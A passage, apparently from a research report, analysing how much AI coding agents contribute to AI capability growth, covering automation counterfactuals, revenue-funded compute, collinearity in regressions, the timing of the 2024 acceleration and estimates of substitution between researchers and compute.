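Their other calculation fixes the set of automated tasks at what it was in 1950. Machines and people keep improving at their historical rates, but machines never take over another task. Annual productivity growth is then about 1 percentage point lower, a reduction of 87%.

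The freeze gives automation so much credit partly because it counts all the later improvement of machines on tasks that firms automated after 1950, not only the saving at the time of the switch. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms account for nearly all growth if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, but for very little if a firm counts as new only in its first year. An earlier freeze also leaves more time for such gains to build up. When Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987 instead, the loss is 50% of productivity growth in retail and software and 20% in computer manufacturing.

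Weak links add to the effect. In the frozen economy, machines become very good at a fixed list of tasks, while all other tasks still depend on people, who improve slowly. Further progress on the machines' tasks therefore adds little to output. Capital's share of income, which determines how much improvements in machines contribute to growth, falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42%.

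The calculation also assumes that nobody adapts. Jones and Tonetti keep the rates of improvement at their historical values, though they say that research effort would presumably shift. Inventors who couldn't automate new tasks might have worked harder on helping people do them, which would have made the loss smaller. The freeze therefore resembles the counterfactual that holds all else fixed.

The 87% figure is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. It falls to 57% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.1 and rises to 134% if the elasticity is 0.5. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in the main calculation and reported that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all growth. The calculation also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated gap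 between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the guaranteed loss would be less than 0.05 points a year, a few per cent of productivity growth.

A similar freeze at Anthropic would fix the list of research tasks that agents did in, say, February 2025. Every later gain from better models on tasks that agents took over after that date would then count as a gain from AI assistance. If the list were frozen in early 2026 instead, less of the same progress would count. The result that the switch itself produces zero gain fits AI research less well, because it requires the cost of using AI for a task to fall gradually below the cost of an engineer. A new model can go from failing at a task to doing it for a fraction of an engineer's cost, so the switch itself saves money at once.

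### Revenue that buys chips

The counterfactual that removes the revenue from AI products depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call economic feedback loops, in which revenue from better models pays for the inputs to the next ones. They say these loops are evidently already operating within individual AI companies, even if AI has done little for the wider economy.

Two such loops operate alongside the one in which AI improves algorithms by doing research:

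1. Revenue pays for more training compute and data, which raise capability directly.
2. Revenue pays for more experimental and research inference compute, which raises capability by improving algorithms. The same money can pay for research staff.

If a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute raised capability by 0.4%, the training-compute part of loop 1 would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration now applies to the combined strength of the economic and research loops, after an adjustment for how past discoveries affect later ones. Because loop 1 requires only customers and chips, progress could pass this threshold even if AI did no research.

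Some of this compute can reasonably be credited to AI assistance. If agents helped improve a model, and the better model attracted more customers, then the chips those customers paid for are partly a result of the agents' work. Holding compute fixed leaves out this effect, which could become large over several years. AI assistance can also increase investment, since a better model makes it easier to raise funds.

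One argument against crediting AI assistance with all of the resulting compute is that other inputs, such as researchers and older chips, also improved the models that brought in the money. Revenue also only loosely determines how much compute laboratories buy. Cunningham and colleagues assume in this part of their model that compute and data grow in proportion to revenue, but they acknowledge that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment. That investment depends on what investors expect from future products, on interest rates and on what rival laboratories are doing. For the industry as a whole, extra revenue may partly raise the price of scarce chips instead of increasing their number.

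The size of the credit depends on whether it covers all the revenue from AI products or only the part that AI assistance caused. In the illustrative year from the earlier growth accounting, training compute accounted for 59% of capability growth and AI assistance for 7 to 10%. Suppose revenue from better models paid for half of the growth in training compute, and AI assistance had caused a tenth of the improvement in those models. Crediting AI assistance with only that tenth of the revenue-funded compute growth adds 59% × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 3 percentage points, for a total share of 10 to 13%. Crediting it with all the compute growth that the revenue paid for adds about 30 points, for a total of 37 to 40%.

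The smaller figure better measures how much AI assistance contributed, because customers would have paid for much of what the models could do even if no agent had helped build them. The true addition is probably small for progress up to 2026. Anthropic had used coding agents for less time than a large data centre takes to build, so most of the new capacity that the agents' work helped pay for had not yet opened, although laboratories can rent existing chips sooner. Because progress brings in revenue that buys compute, compute is partly a result of progress, and any regression that treats it only as a cause is biased.

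## Why a time series cannot separate inputs that grow together

Growth accounting takes its weights from spending. An analyst with several years of figures could try to estimate the weights from the record of progress instead, using a regression that finds the values that best fit past scores:

capability index = constant + a × log(training compute) + b × log(staff) + c × log(AI assistance) + error

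Each weight is the number of index points associated with a 2.7-fold increase in an input, which is a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm. If c were 2 and AI assistance had grown tenfold in a year (a rise of 2.30 in logs), AI assistance would account for 4.6 points of that year's gain. The regression requires no cost shares and no assumption that laboratories spend their money well, but it can separate the effects of inputs only if they move separately, and laboratories' inputs have mostly risen together.

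### Collinearity

Suppose staff stays constant, training compute grows exactly fivefold a year (1.61 in logs), AI assistance grows exactly tenfold, and the index rises 15 points a year. Any weights for which 1.61a + 2.30c = 15 fit the record perfectly:

| Points per log unit of compute (a) | Points per log unit of AI assistance (c) | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 6.5 | 2.0 | 30% |
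| 0 | 6.5 | 100% |

Statisticians call inputs that grow together collinear. If each input grows at a constant rate, its logarithm is a straight line against time, and any one of these lines can be rescaled and shifted to match another. A regression therefore can't separate their effects unless some input departs from its trend, as when compute stalls for a quarter while engineers keep adopting agents.

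Real inputs do depart from trend a little, which makes the weights estimable in principle but very imprecise. The variance of an estimated weight is:

variance = s² ÷ [n × v × (1 − R²)]

Here s² is the variance of the error, n is the number of observations, v is the variance of the input in question, and R² is the fraction of that variance that the other inputs predict. With two inputs, R² is the square of their correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, 1 − R² is about 0.02, so the variance of the estimate is about 50 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and the standard error is about seven times as large. The standard error of an estimate of 2 would rise from 0.5 to 3.5, making the estimate compatible with AI assistance having no effect or accounting for the whole gain.

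A correlation of 0.99 is not extreme. If a laboratory's compute grew fivefold a year and typically sat 20% above or below that trend, the logarithm of its compute would have a correlation of 0.99 with time over three years. The deviations are small compared with the 125-fold increase over that period.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats the problem as a loss of sample size. It multiplies the number of observations by 1 − R² to get the number of uncorrelated observations that would be equally informative. In a well-known series on US productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 annual figures to the equivalent of about three. For AI, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* counts only 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. If the correlation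 were 0.99, those 17 would be equivalent to about a third of one uncorrelated observation. Matching the information in 17 uncorrelated observations would take 50 times as many records, or two centuries at the same rate. Weekly figures for the same four years would add little unless the inputs diverged more from week to week.

Dropping one input from the regression gives a precise estimate of a combined effect, not of each input's separate effect. In the example, leaving out AI assistance gives compute a weight of 9.3 with a small standard error, because compute stands in for everything else that grew.

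### What decades of data leave undetermined

Collinearity does less damage to some combinations of parameters than to the parameters themselves. Erdil and colleagues study a standard equation for research:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (technology)^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the return to research used in growth accounting, and when growth is steady, two average growth rates are enough to estimate it.

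For US productivity, Erdil and colleagues estimate the ratio of λ to β at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 once they exclude negative values of λ. Their estimates of the individual parameters are 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51). They can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes the growing number of researchers drove productivity must have reasons from outside these data.

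This matters for AI because λ determines how soon a sudden rise in research effort produces gains. The growth-accounting example in which only a quarter of the gain appears in the first year depended on λ being 0.5. Steady historical growth can give a good estimate of the long-run return while leaving λ almost unknown, but an analyst needs λ to judge the effect of agents that laboratories adopted within the past two years.

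### Capability that buys compute

The departures from trend that remain are often a response to capability, because better models bring in money for chips. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Suppose each log unit of compute adds 6.5 index points. Luck with methods typically moves the index 3 points above or below its trend, and compute budgets vary by about 20% for unrelated reasons. Suppose also that investors pay for 3% more compute for every point by which the index beats its trend. Even with unlimited data, the regression would estimate that each log unit of compute adds about 11 points instead of the true 6.5. A lucky discovery raises the index and then the compute budget, so the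 regression attributes part of the discovery's effect to compute.

AI assistance has the same problem more directly, because a laboratory's agents run on its own models. Any measure of AI assistance that accounts for the models' quality therefore rises whenever the index does. Using last year's inputs instead of this year's helps only if nobody expected the better models. But laboratories and their investors order data centres years ahead because they expect better models, so past spending also depends on future capability.

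Some published compute figures are also estimated from the benchmark scores they would have to explain. The data Epoch AI released with its analysis includes such estimates of training compute for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Regressing scores on compute for those models would partly recover the formula Epoch AI used to estimate the compute. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the data set has only a judgement that training each very likely took more than 10^25 operations.

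### Inputs that nobody measured

An input missing from the regression doesn't simply end up in the error. If it grew alongside a measured input, the measured one takes the credit. With one measured input, the size of the mistake is:

bias = effect of the missing input × its growth per unit of growth in the measured input

Suppose better post-training adds 4 points a year while AI assistance grows by 2.30 log units a year. Leaving post-training out of the model raises the estimated weight on AI assistance by 4 ÷ 2.30, or about 1.7, so a true weight of 2 is estimated as 3.7.

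Growth in post-training is hard to see even in good data on total training compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, took about 10% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's notes. For Grok 4, which xAI released three months later, Epoch AI thinks the figure was between 10% and 100%. At the upper end, reinforcement learning compute would have grown tenfold relative to pre-training, but total training compute would have grown only 1.8-fold for the same amount of pre-training. Training data are even harder to measure, because laboratories rarely publish how much they buy or generate, and no common unit covers both a page of text and a set of practice problems.

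Erdil and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they studied software. The number of programmers is an obvious measure of research effort, but the computing power available for experiments also grew, and it too improved the programs. For chess engines, an analyst could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so using it gives a lower estimate of the return to research.

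The measure of output is uncertain too. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues infer software efficiency from playing strength, treating every 143 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, as a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added neural networks and its measured efficiency jumped. Anyone fitting an equation that assumes smooth progress has to attribute such a jump to research effort in the same months or to chance, and how they model chance substantially changes the estimates. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of inputs fits the data significantly better than assuming inputs don't matter, so the data can't be relied on to show which measure of inputs is right either.

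### Substitution or improvement

The regression above also assumes that each input's effect doesn't depend on the others. To find out whether agents replace engineers, an analyst must also estimate the elasticity of substitution, and even perfect data on one laboratory would not be enough for that. In 1978 the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that an analyst can't identify both this elasticity and biased technical change, meaning improvement that favours one input over another, from a single history of output, inputs and prices. Almost any elasticity fits the history if the analyst assumes a suitable pattern of improvement.

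A version with two inputs shows why. If a laboratory minimises its costs and the elasticity is constant, then in logarithms:

growth in AI use relative to staff = elasticity × fall in AI's relative price + (elasticity − 1) × growth in AI's relative quality

Suppose an hour of agent time becomes ten times cheaper relative to an hour of an engineer's time, and the laboratory uses a hundred times as many agent hours per engineer. An elasticity of substitution of 2 fits these figures if the productivity of an agent hour did not change. An elasticity of 1.5 fits them equally well if each agent hour became ten times as productive, as does an elasticity of 1.33 if each became a hundred times as productive. Another year of data adds another equation, but also another unknown change in productivity.

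The assumed change in AI quality affects how much credit AI gets. If quality stayed the same, effective AI assistance grew a hundredfold relative to staff. If quality improved tenfold, effective assistance grew a thousandfold, which is 1.5 times as much growth on a log scale. With staff numbers and staff quality constant, AI's contribution to research effort would then also be 1.5 times as large for the same record of spending.

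León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman argued in 2010 that economists had drawn too pessimistic a lesson from the theorem. They generated artificial data with known answers, assuming a constant elasticity and smooth technical change, and tested which estimation methods recovered those answers. Estimating a single equation often failed. Estimating the production function together with the equations that link each input's price to its marginal product worked much better, especially when they expressed every quantity relative to a common starting point. This result is consistent with the theorem because the extra assumptions rule out the patterns of improvement that would otherwise fit the data.

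Those assumptions suit a national economy better than an AI laboratory. Agents improve in jumps when a new model arrives, and a laboratory short of chips pays less for compute than the compute is worth to it. Measuring quality separately would be more useful. The rough exchange rate from growth accounting, 0.15 to 0.3 log units of extra computation per index point, would make a 15-point improvement worth about a 10- to 90-fold gain in quality. The invented laboratory's elasticity would then lie between about 1.3 and 1.5. This estimate would be only as reliable as the exchange rate, but researchers can test that rate with experiments.

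### Dating the 2024 acceleration

Timing can rule out some causes even when a regression can't separate their effects. Epoch AI finds that its index began to rise faster around 8 April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Anthropic launched Claude Code ten months later, and models released in spring 2024 had already taken months to develop, so coding agents could not have started this acceleration. Older tools such as autocomplete and chatbots existed by then, but at Anthropic they wrote very little of the code.

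*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the index. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming how capability changes over time, so it doesn't build a change of pace into the scores. To find when the pace changed, Epoch AI kept only the models that scored higher than every earlier model. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two straight lines that met at each one, and chose the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

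Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI used two standard scores with such a penalty, AIC and BIC. The evidence favours a break by 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. In resampled versions of the data, the break scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. With only 17 points, however, statisticians normally use a stricter version of AIC, which lowers the ratio from 13.5 to about 4.

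A gradual acceleration is also possible. Epoch AI did not compare the break with smooth exponential growth, but it published the scores, so others can easily run similar tests. A quadratic curve, which bends steadily upwards, fits the 17 points better than a straight line but somewhat worse than the break. On the stricter measure of fit, the break's advantage over the curve is less than 2 to 1. If progress sped up gradually, there is no single date that a cause must come before.

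The evidence for a slow period before the break also comes from only six of the 17 models, the ones released before April 2024. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.8 points, a small margin given that the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break is also wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024, but it still ends six months before Claude Code was released.

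Uncertainty about the date of the break matters more when the proposed cause came close to it, as reasoning models did. METR's time horizon, another measure of capability, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in that series to October 2024, just after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates it to February or March 2024 and objects that several models without native reasoning already lie on the faster trend. On that date, about eight months before Epoch AI's, the acceleration began before the release of the reasoning models that are supposed to have caused it.

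A test that assumes the date of the break instead of searching for it can mislead even more. Suppose an analyst believed that coding agents caused the acceleration and set the break at 24 February 2025, the day Claude Code came out. Epoch AI's 17 data points would then give growth of about 10 points a year before the launch and 19 after it, an apparent doubling. This break fits the data better than no break (the sum of squared errors is 193, compared with 237) but worse than a break in April 2024 (138). The acceleration had already happened before the launch, but the analyst would see that only by trying other dates.

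### What the timing leaves open

AI assistance may have later sustained a pace of progress that something else began. Suppose new training methods added 7 points a year to the index at first but only 3 points two years later, because they had started from a small base and laboratories could no longer expand them as quickly. If the contribution of AI assistance had grown from zero to 4 points a year over the same period, the index would have kept rising in a straight line. The index would also have risen in the same straight line if the methods had gone on adding 7 points a year and AI assistance had added nothing.

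The public record since 2024 is consistent with both explanations. Epoch AI describes the frontier as rising in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and on those three a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. Neither analysis describes a second acceleration across the industry as coding agents spread.

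Epoch AI's break and the February 2025 adoption date also largely describe different companies. Of the 17 record-setting models, ten came from OpenAI and five from Google, including DeepMind. The best evidence on adoption, a detailed history of when engineers took up agents, comes from Anthropic, which produced only one of the 17, Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI or Google could have used AI assistance earlier, although nothing public suggests they used enough before April 2024 to double the pace.

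METR's findings make it possible to apply the timing argument to a single company. Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 began eight months after Claude Code's release, so AI assistance could have caused it. Here, too, the result depends heavily on a few models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that capability took a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise grew at its old rate. Such a step would raise the average growth rate for a while without changing the rate afterwards. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR's overall judgement is a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports.

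METR also warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and Epoch AI's scores partly support this. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's models improved by about 12.5 points a year, while the industry record rose by almost 15 points a year. Anthropic had the best model at the start of that period but was more than three points behind at the end, so some of its faster progress afterwards may have been catching up. If Anthropic's own index behaves like Epoch AI's, 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace is about 1.6 times the pace at which the industry record rose over the same period.

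METR used internal data on training compute to rule out faster growth in that input, which outsiders could not have done. Experimental compute, data or post-training methods could still have changed in the same months. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check.

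## Substitution between researchers and compute

Ruling out faster growth in training compute leaves AI assistance as one possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But coding agents mainly supply research labour, and extra labour may achieve little without extra experimental compute. AI labour can speed up progress a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether it can replace experiments.

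With ten times the labour, the laboratory that wants to know whether a different mix of training text improves mathematics could save compute by reanalysing old runs, designing a smaller test that answers the same question, and stopping a failing run on its first day. But if the effect shows up only in large models, the laboratory still needs a large run and has to wait for chips, however much labour it has.

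### A production function with a constant elasticity

Economists often describe both cases with a single formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average with weight γ on compute, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, the more plentiful input dominates the average, so plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is well below 1, the scarcer input dominates. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes compute^γ × labour^(1 − γ).

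If both inputs start at 1, γ is compute's share of costs in a cost-minimising laboratory. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75%, so 0.6 is a reasonable value for γ. The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
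|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.37 | 3.7 | 26 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 6.3 | no ceiling |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

For example, if labour grows tenfold and the elasticity is 2.58, ρ is 0.61 and 10^0.61 is about 4.1. The weighted average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 4.1, or 2.24, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives a 3.7-fold increase in effort. At an elasticity of 0.1, ρ is −9, so the labour term almost vanishes and effort can't rise more than 6%.

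The first 1% of extra labour adds 0.4% to research effort in every row. The elasticity matters only for larger changes, because it determines how labour's weight changes as labour grows. After a tenfold increase in labour, another 1% adds 0.73% at an elasticity of 2.58, still 0.4% at 1, and almost nothing at 0.1.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

As prices changed, laboratories had to decide how much compute and how many people to buy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used those decisions to make a first estimate of the elasticity for frontier AI research. They assumed, as growth accounting does, that a laboratory minimises its costs, which leads to this equation:

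log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If the price of compute halves and wages don't change, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that compute per employee rises sixfold and spending on compute triples relative to spending on staff. At an elasticity of 0.1, compute per employee rises only 7%, so spending on compute falls by almost half relative to spending on staff.

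The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years (one laboratory in one year), although the year ranges listed in the paper add up to 25. A separate constant for each laboratory accounts for lasting differences in productivity. This baseline gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in simulations that allow for errors in the data.

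The baseline takes no account of the growing size of final training runs. A test that told OpenAI a lot about GPT-2 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers work with a number of near-frontier experiments instead of a quantity of compute. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant that allows for learning from smaller runs. The regression gains one control:

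log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log(training compute)

The estimated elasticity is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 in the simulations). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements. With the larger standard error, the estimate is also consistent with values up to about 0.7.

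### Why one control reverses the result

Whitfill and Wu explain the reversal by how the price of each input changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as firms do when inputs are substitutes. But the amount of compute used in final training runs grew faster than its price fell. If compute halves in price while final runs grow tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as they became more expensive relative to staff, as firms do when they can't easily replace an input.

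Whitfill and Wu also count the reversal as evidence against the baseline, because adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate if the baseline is correct. This argument is weak, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and set it at one third of training compute throughout. Training compute is therefore part of the regression's outcome variable, and controlling for it leaves only headcount to be explained.

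Controlling for training compute could even change the sign of a correct estimate. Suppose the true elasticity is 2.58 and headcount rises 1% for every 1% rise in the relative price of labour, so training compute rises 3.58%. Suppose also that compute per employee and headcount vary independently around these trends, and that the variance is three times as large for compute per employee. The regression then gives training compute a coefficient of 0.75 and estimates the elasticity at 2.58 − 0.75 × 3.58, or about −0.10, even with unlimited data. The second result would therefore look much the same if the baseline were right, although this doesn't show that it is.

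### Imputed data and missing AI labour

Whitfill and Wu took the one-third ratio from a report by The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every laboratory and year. They call it the coarsest of their variables and warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, since a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is very different. If research compute means everything except the final run, it was about nine times the compute for that run.

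Whitfill argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that such an error needn't bias the estimate. If true research compute were always 27 times the assumed figure, taking logs would move the whole error into the constant. The estimate is biased only if the error changes with the relative price of labour. He agreed, however, that the problem should make readers less certain. Compute got cheaper throughout the decade, so an error that drifted over that time would bias the estimate. If the ratio of true to assumed compute rose 1% for every 1% rise in labour's relative price, the baseline elasticity would be 3.58. If the ratio fell by as much, the elasticity would be 1.58.

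Wages are only slightly better documented. Financial statements cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, a total of 13 firm-years. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job postings, salary websites, visa records and news reports. Headcounts include operations and product staff, so the estimates assume that researchers remained a constant fraction of employees. For compute, Whitfill and Wu used rental prices and partly guessed which chips each laboratory was renting.

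Whitfill and Wu assume that AI supplied no research labour before 2025, so they measure labour by human staff alone. They think this is very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Dropping 2024 barely changes either result (2.64 and −0.13). The assumption makes the data easier to interpret, but it also means the study measures how well people replace compute. Applying the result to coding agents requires also assuming that an agent's work is equivalent to a person's.

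The paper describes all the results as qualitatively similar, but in other checks the baseline elasticity falls to 1.49 from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. An elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so researchers and compute would be weak complements. An instrument based on local wages for skilled workers gives 2.77 for the baseline and 0.13 for the frontier version. The instrument doesn't correct the compute data, which are the same in every version.

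### Objections and replies

Commenters on the forum questioned whether laboratories minimise their costs as the equation requires. Whitfill agreed that hiring very quickly has costs beyond wages and that large buyers of chips may get discounts. He thought these costs had probably changed over time, since OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their staff aggressively between 2021 and 2024, and that the change would bias the estimate. Controlling for the previous year's staff might correct part of the bias.

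One commenter suspected that Anthropic spends far too little on people, given how much another researcher would contribute, and guessed that its wage spending was about 0.28 times its research compute spending. Whitfill replied that the best available figures, for OpenAI in 2024, are $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of 0.7. If Anthropic's ratio was similar, the imbalance is smaller than the commenter thought, but an extra dollar spent on staff may still have produced a different amount of research than an extra dollar spent on compute.

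Whitfill also accepted that the elasticity may change as the industry grows. If it fell below 1, AI could speed up research for a while before a shortage of compute slowed it again. If the elasticity did change, a single average for 2014 to 2024 might describe neither the early years, when DeepMind supplied most of the data, nor the period when laboratories adopted agents.

Better algorithms also complicate the estimate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could accelerate itself without more chips, points out that a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill agreed that the baseline therefore understated how quickly the price of effective compute was falling. If algorithms make each computation do 3% more for every 1%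 fall in its price, effective compute per employee rises by 5.58% while its price falls by 4%, and the elasticity is about 1.4 instead of 2.58. This is a practical example of the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified.

The correction doesn't change the frontier version, because better algorithms make the final run and the experiments equally more efficient. Whitfill suggested that a laboratory could avoid this by keeping its largest models the same size, so that it could run more near-frontier experiments each year with the same chips.

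### A laboratory of slow researchers

If a laboratory kept today's chips but its researchers thought ten times more slowly, with no loss of skill, its research effort would fall. With a compute weight of 0.6, it would fall to 56% of the normal level at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, to 40% at 1, and to 11% at 0.1.

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.1, slowing researchers tenfold cuts research effort by almost nine tenths, but speeding them up tenfold adds only 6%. Today's researchers would then be almost exactly at the speed beyond which faster thinking barely helps. Critics of the complementarity view find this coincidence hard to believe. They argue that if slower researchers would be so much less productive, faster ones should be considerably more productive.

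One possible explanation for the coincidence is that a laboratory minimising its costs buys strong complements in nearly the right proportions, so neither is in large surplus. The slow laboratory would therefore have bought fewer chips. This explanation works for long-planned budgets, but it also implies that, at an elasticity of 0.1, the slow laboratory would gain nothing if it were given twice as many chips. That is hard to accept, because its researchers could run every test at full scale, or let a program search through thousands of model designs while they thought about the results.

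Forethought adds a historical argument against strict complementarity. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. However, the chip supply available to a few leading laboratories may have grown faster than the world's, so these experiments could still be a bottleneck.

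Forethought also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one, instead of the median. The median answer was six times. The CES function with a compute weight of 0.6 can produce that result only if the elasticity is at least 0.78, even if each of the best researchers were worth an unlimited number of median ones. Eight guesses are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so their estimates don't directly address the effect of researcher quality.

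People have often used the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 in the first table in place of evidence about AI. That estimate describes how American factories combine labour and machines. An AI laboratory can learn from a small model, whereas a factory can't learn much from building a miniature washing machine. Forethought therefore expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 for AI research. That range is a judgement, but it seems more plausible than either of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates.

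### Implications for AI's share

The table shows what each elasticity would imply for past progress, using the illustrative year from growth accounting. In that year, staff and experimental compute both triple, and improvements in algorithmic efficiency account for 41% of capability growth. AI assistance either doubles the laboratory's total research labour or multiplies it by ten. Each case is compared with a laboratory with the same staff and chips but no AI assistance. The first percentage is AI's share of the growth in research effort, and the percentage in brackets is its share of capability growth.

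| Elasticity | AI doubles labour | AI multiplies labour by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 22% (9%) | 54% (22%) |
| 1 | 20% (8%) | 46% (19%) |
| 0.7 | 19% (8%) | 38% (16%) |
| 0.1 | 5% (2%) | 5% (2%) |

If AI agents supplied a modest amount of labour, any elasticity of substitution from 0.7 to 2.58 gives nearly the same estimate of AI's contribution to capability growth. The amount of labour the agents supplied matters more than whether the elasticity is slightly above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is the exception, because it limits AI's contribution to about 2% of capability growth however much work the agents did.

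That limit is hard to reconcile with METR's reported view that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.1, extra labour alone could speed up discovery by 6% at most, which is far too little to explain most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress. If METR is roughly right, then either AI labour replaces experiments more easily than the frontier estimate suggests, or AI also helps in ways the model doesn't include.

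Forecasts depend more heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. If it is above 1, AI that fully replaces researchers could sustain an acceleration with a fixed stock of chips, provided the return to research exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill set that weight at one third, which brings all their estimates below the threshold. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually limits the gain, unless discoveries make further discoveries easier fast enough to sustain the acceleration by themselves.

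No later study has settled the elasticity. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest running a randomised trial of staff and compute budgets, and asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. On the figures in the first table, doubling the researchers would raise research effort by 6% at an elasticity of 0.1 and by 29 to 37% at 0.7 or above. Good answers from managers could therefore test the view that researchers and compute are extreme complements, but they could hardly distinguish an elasticity of 0.7 from one of 2.58.

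*TasteVal* (2026) measures a different way for AI to reduce the need for compute, which is by choosing better experiments. It compares AI systems with human experts at this task and finds that each 4.6-point rise in the ECI doubles the effective amount of experimental compute. A 15-point gain would then multiply effective experimental compute by almost ten. With the 65% cost share from the illustrative year, that would add about 1.5 to the logarithmic growth of research effort, more than all the inputs in the original example combined.

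Such a gain would matter even if researchers and experiments were perfect complements, because it would make the scarce input more productive. But the tasks in *TasteVal* run on a single chip and can be scored quickly and reliably, whereas a frontier laboratory runs many large experiments in parallel. A laboratory would also have to let AI choose the experiments, and would benefit only when the AI chose better than its own researchers.

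## What is public about laboratories' compute, spending and staff

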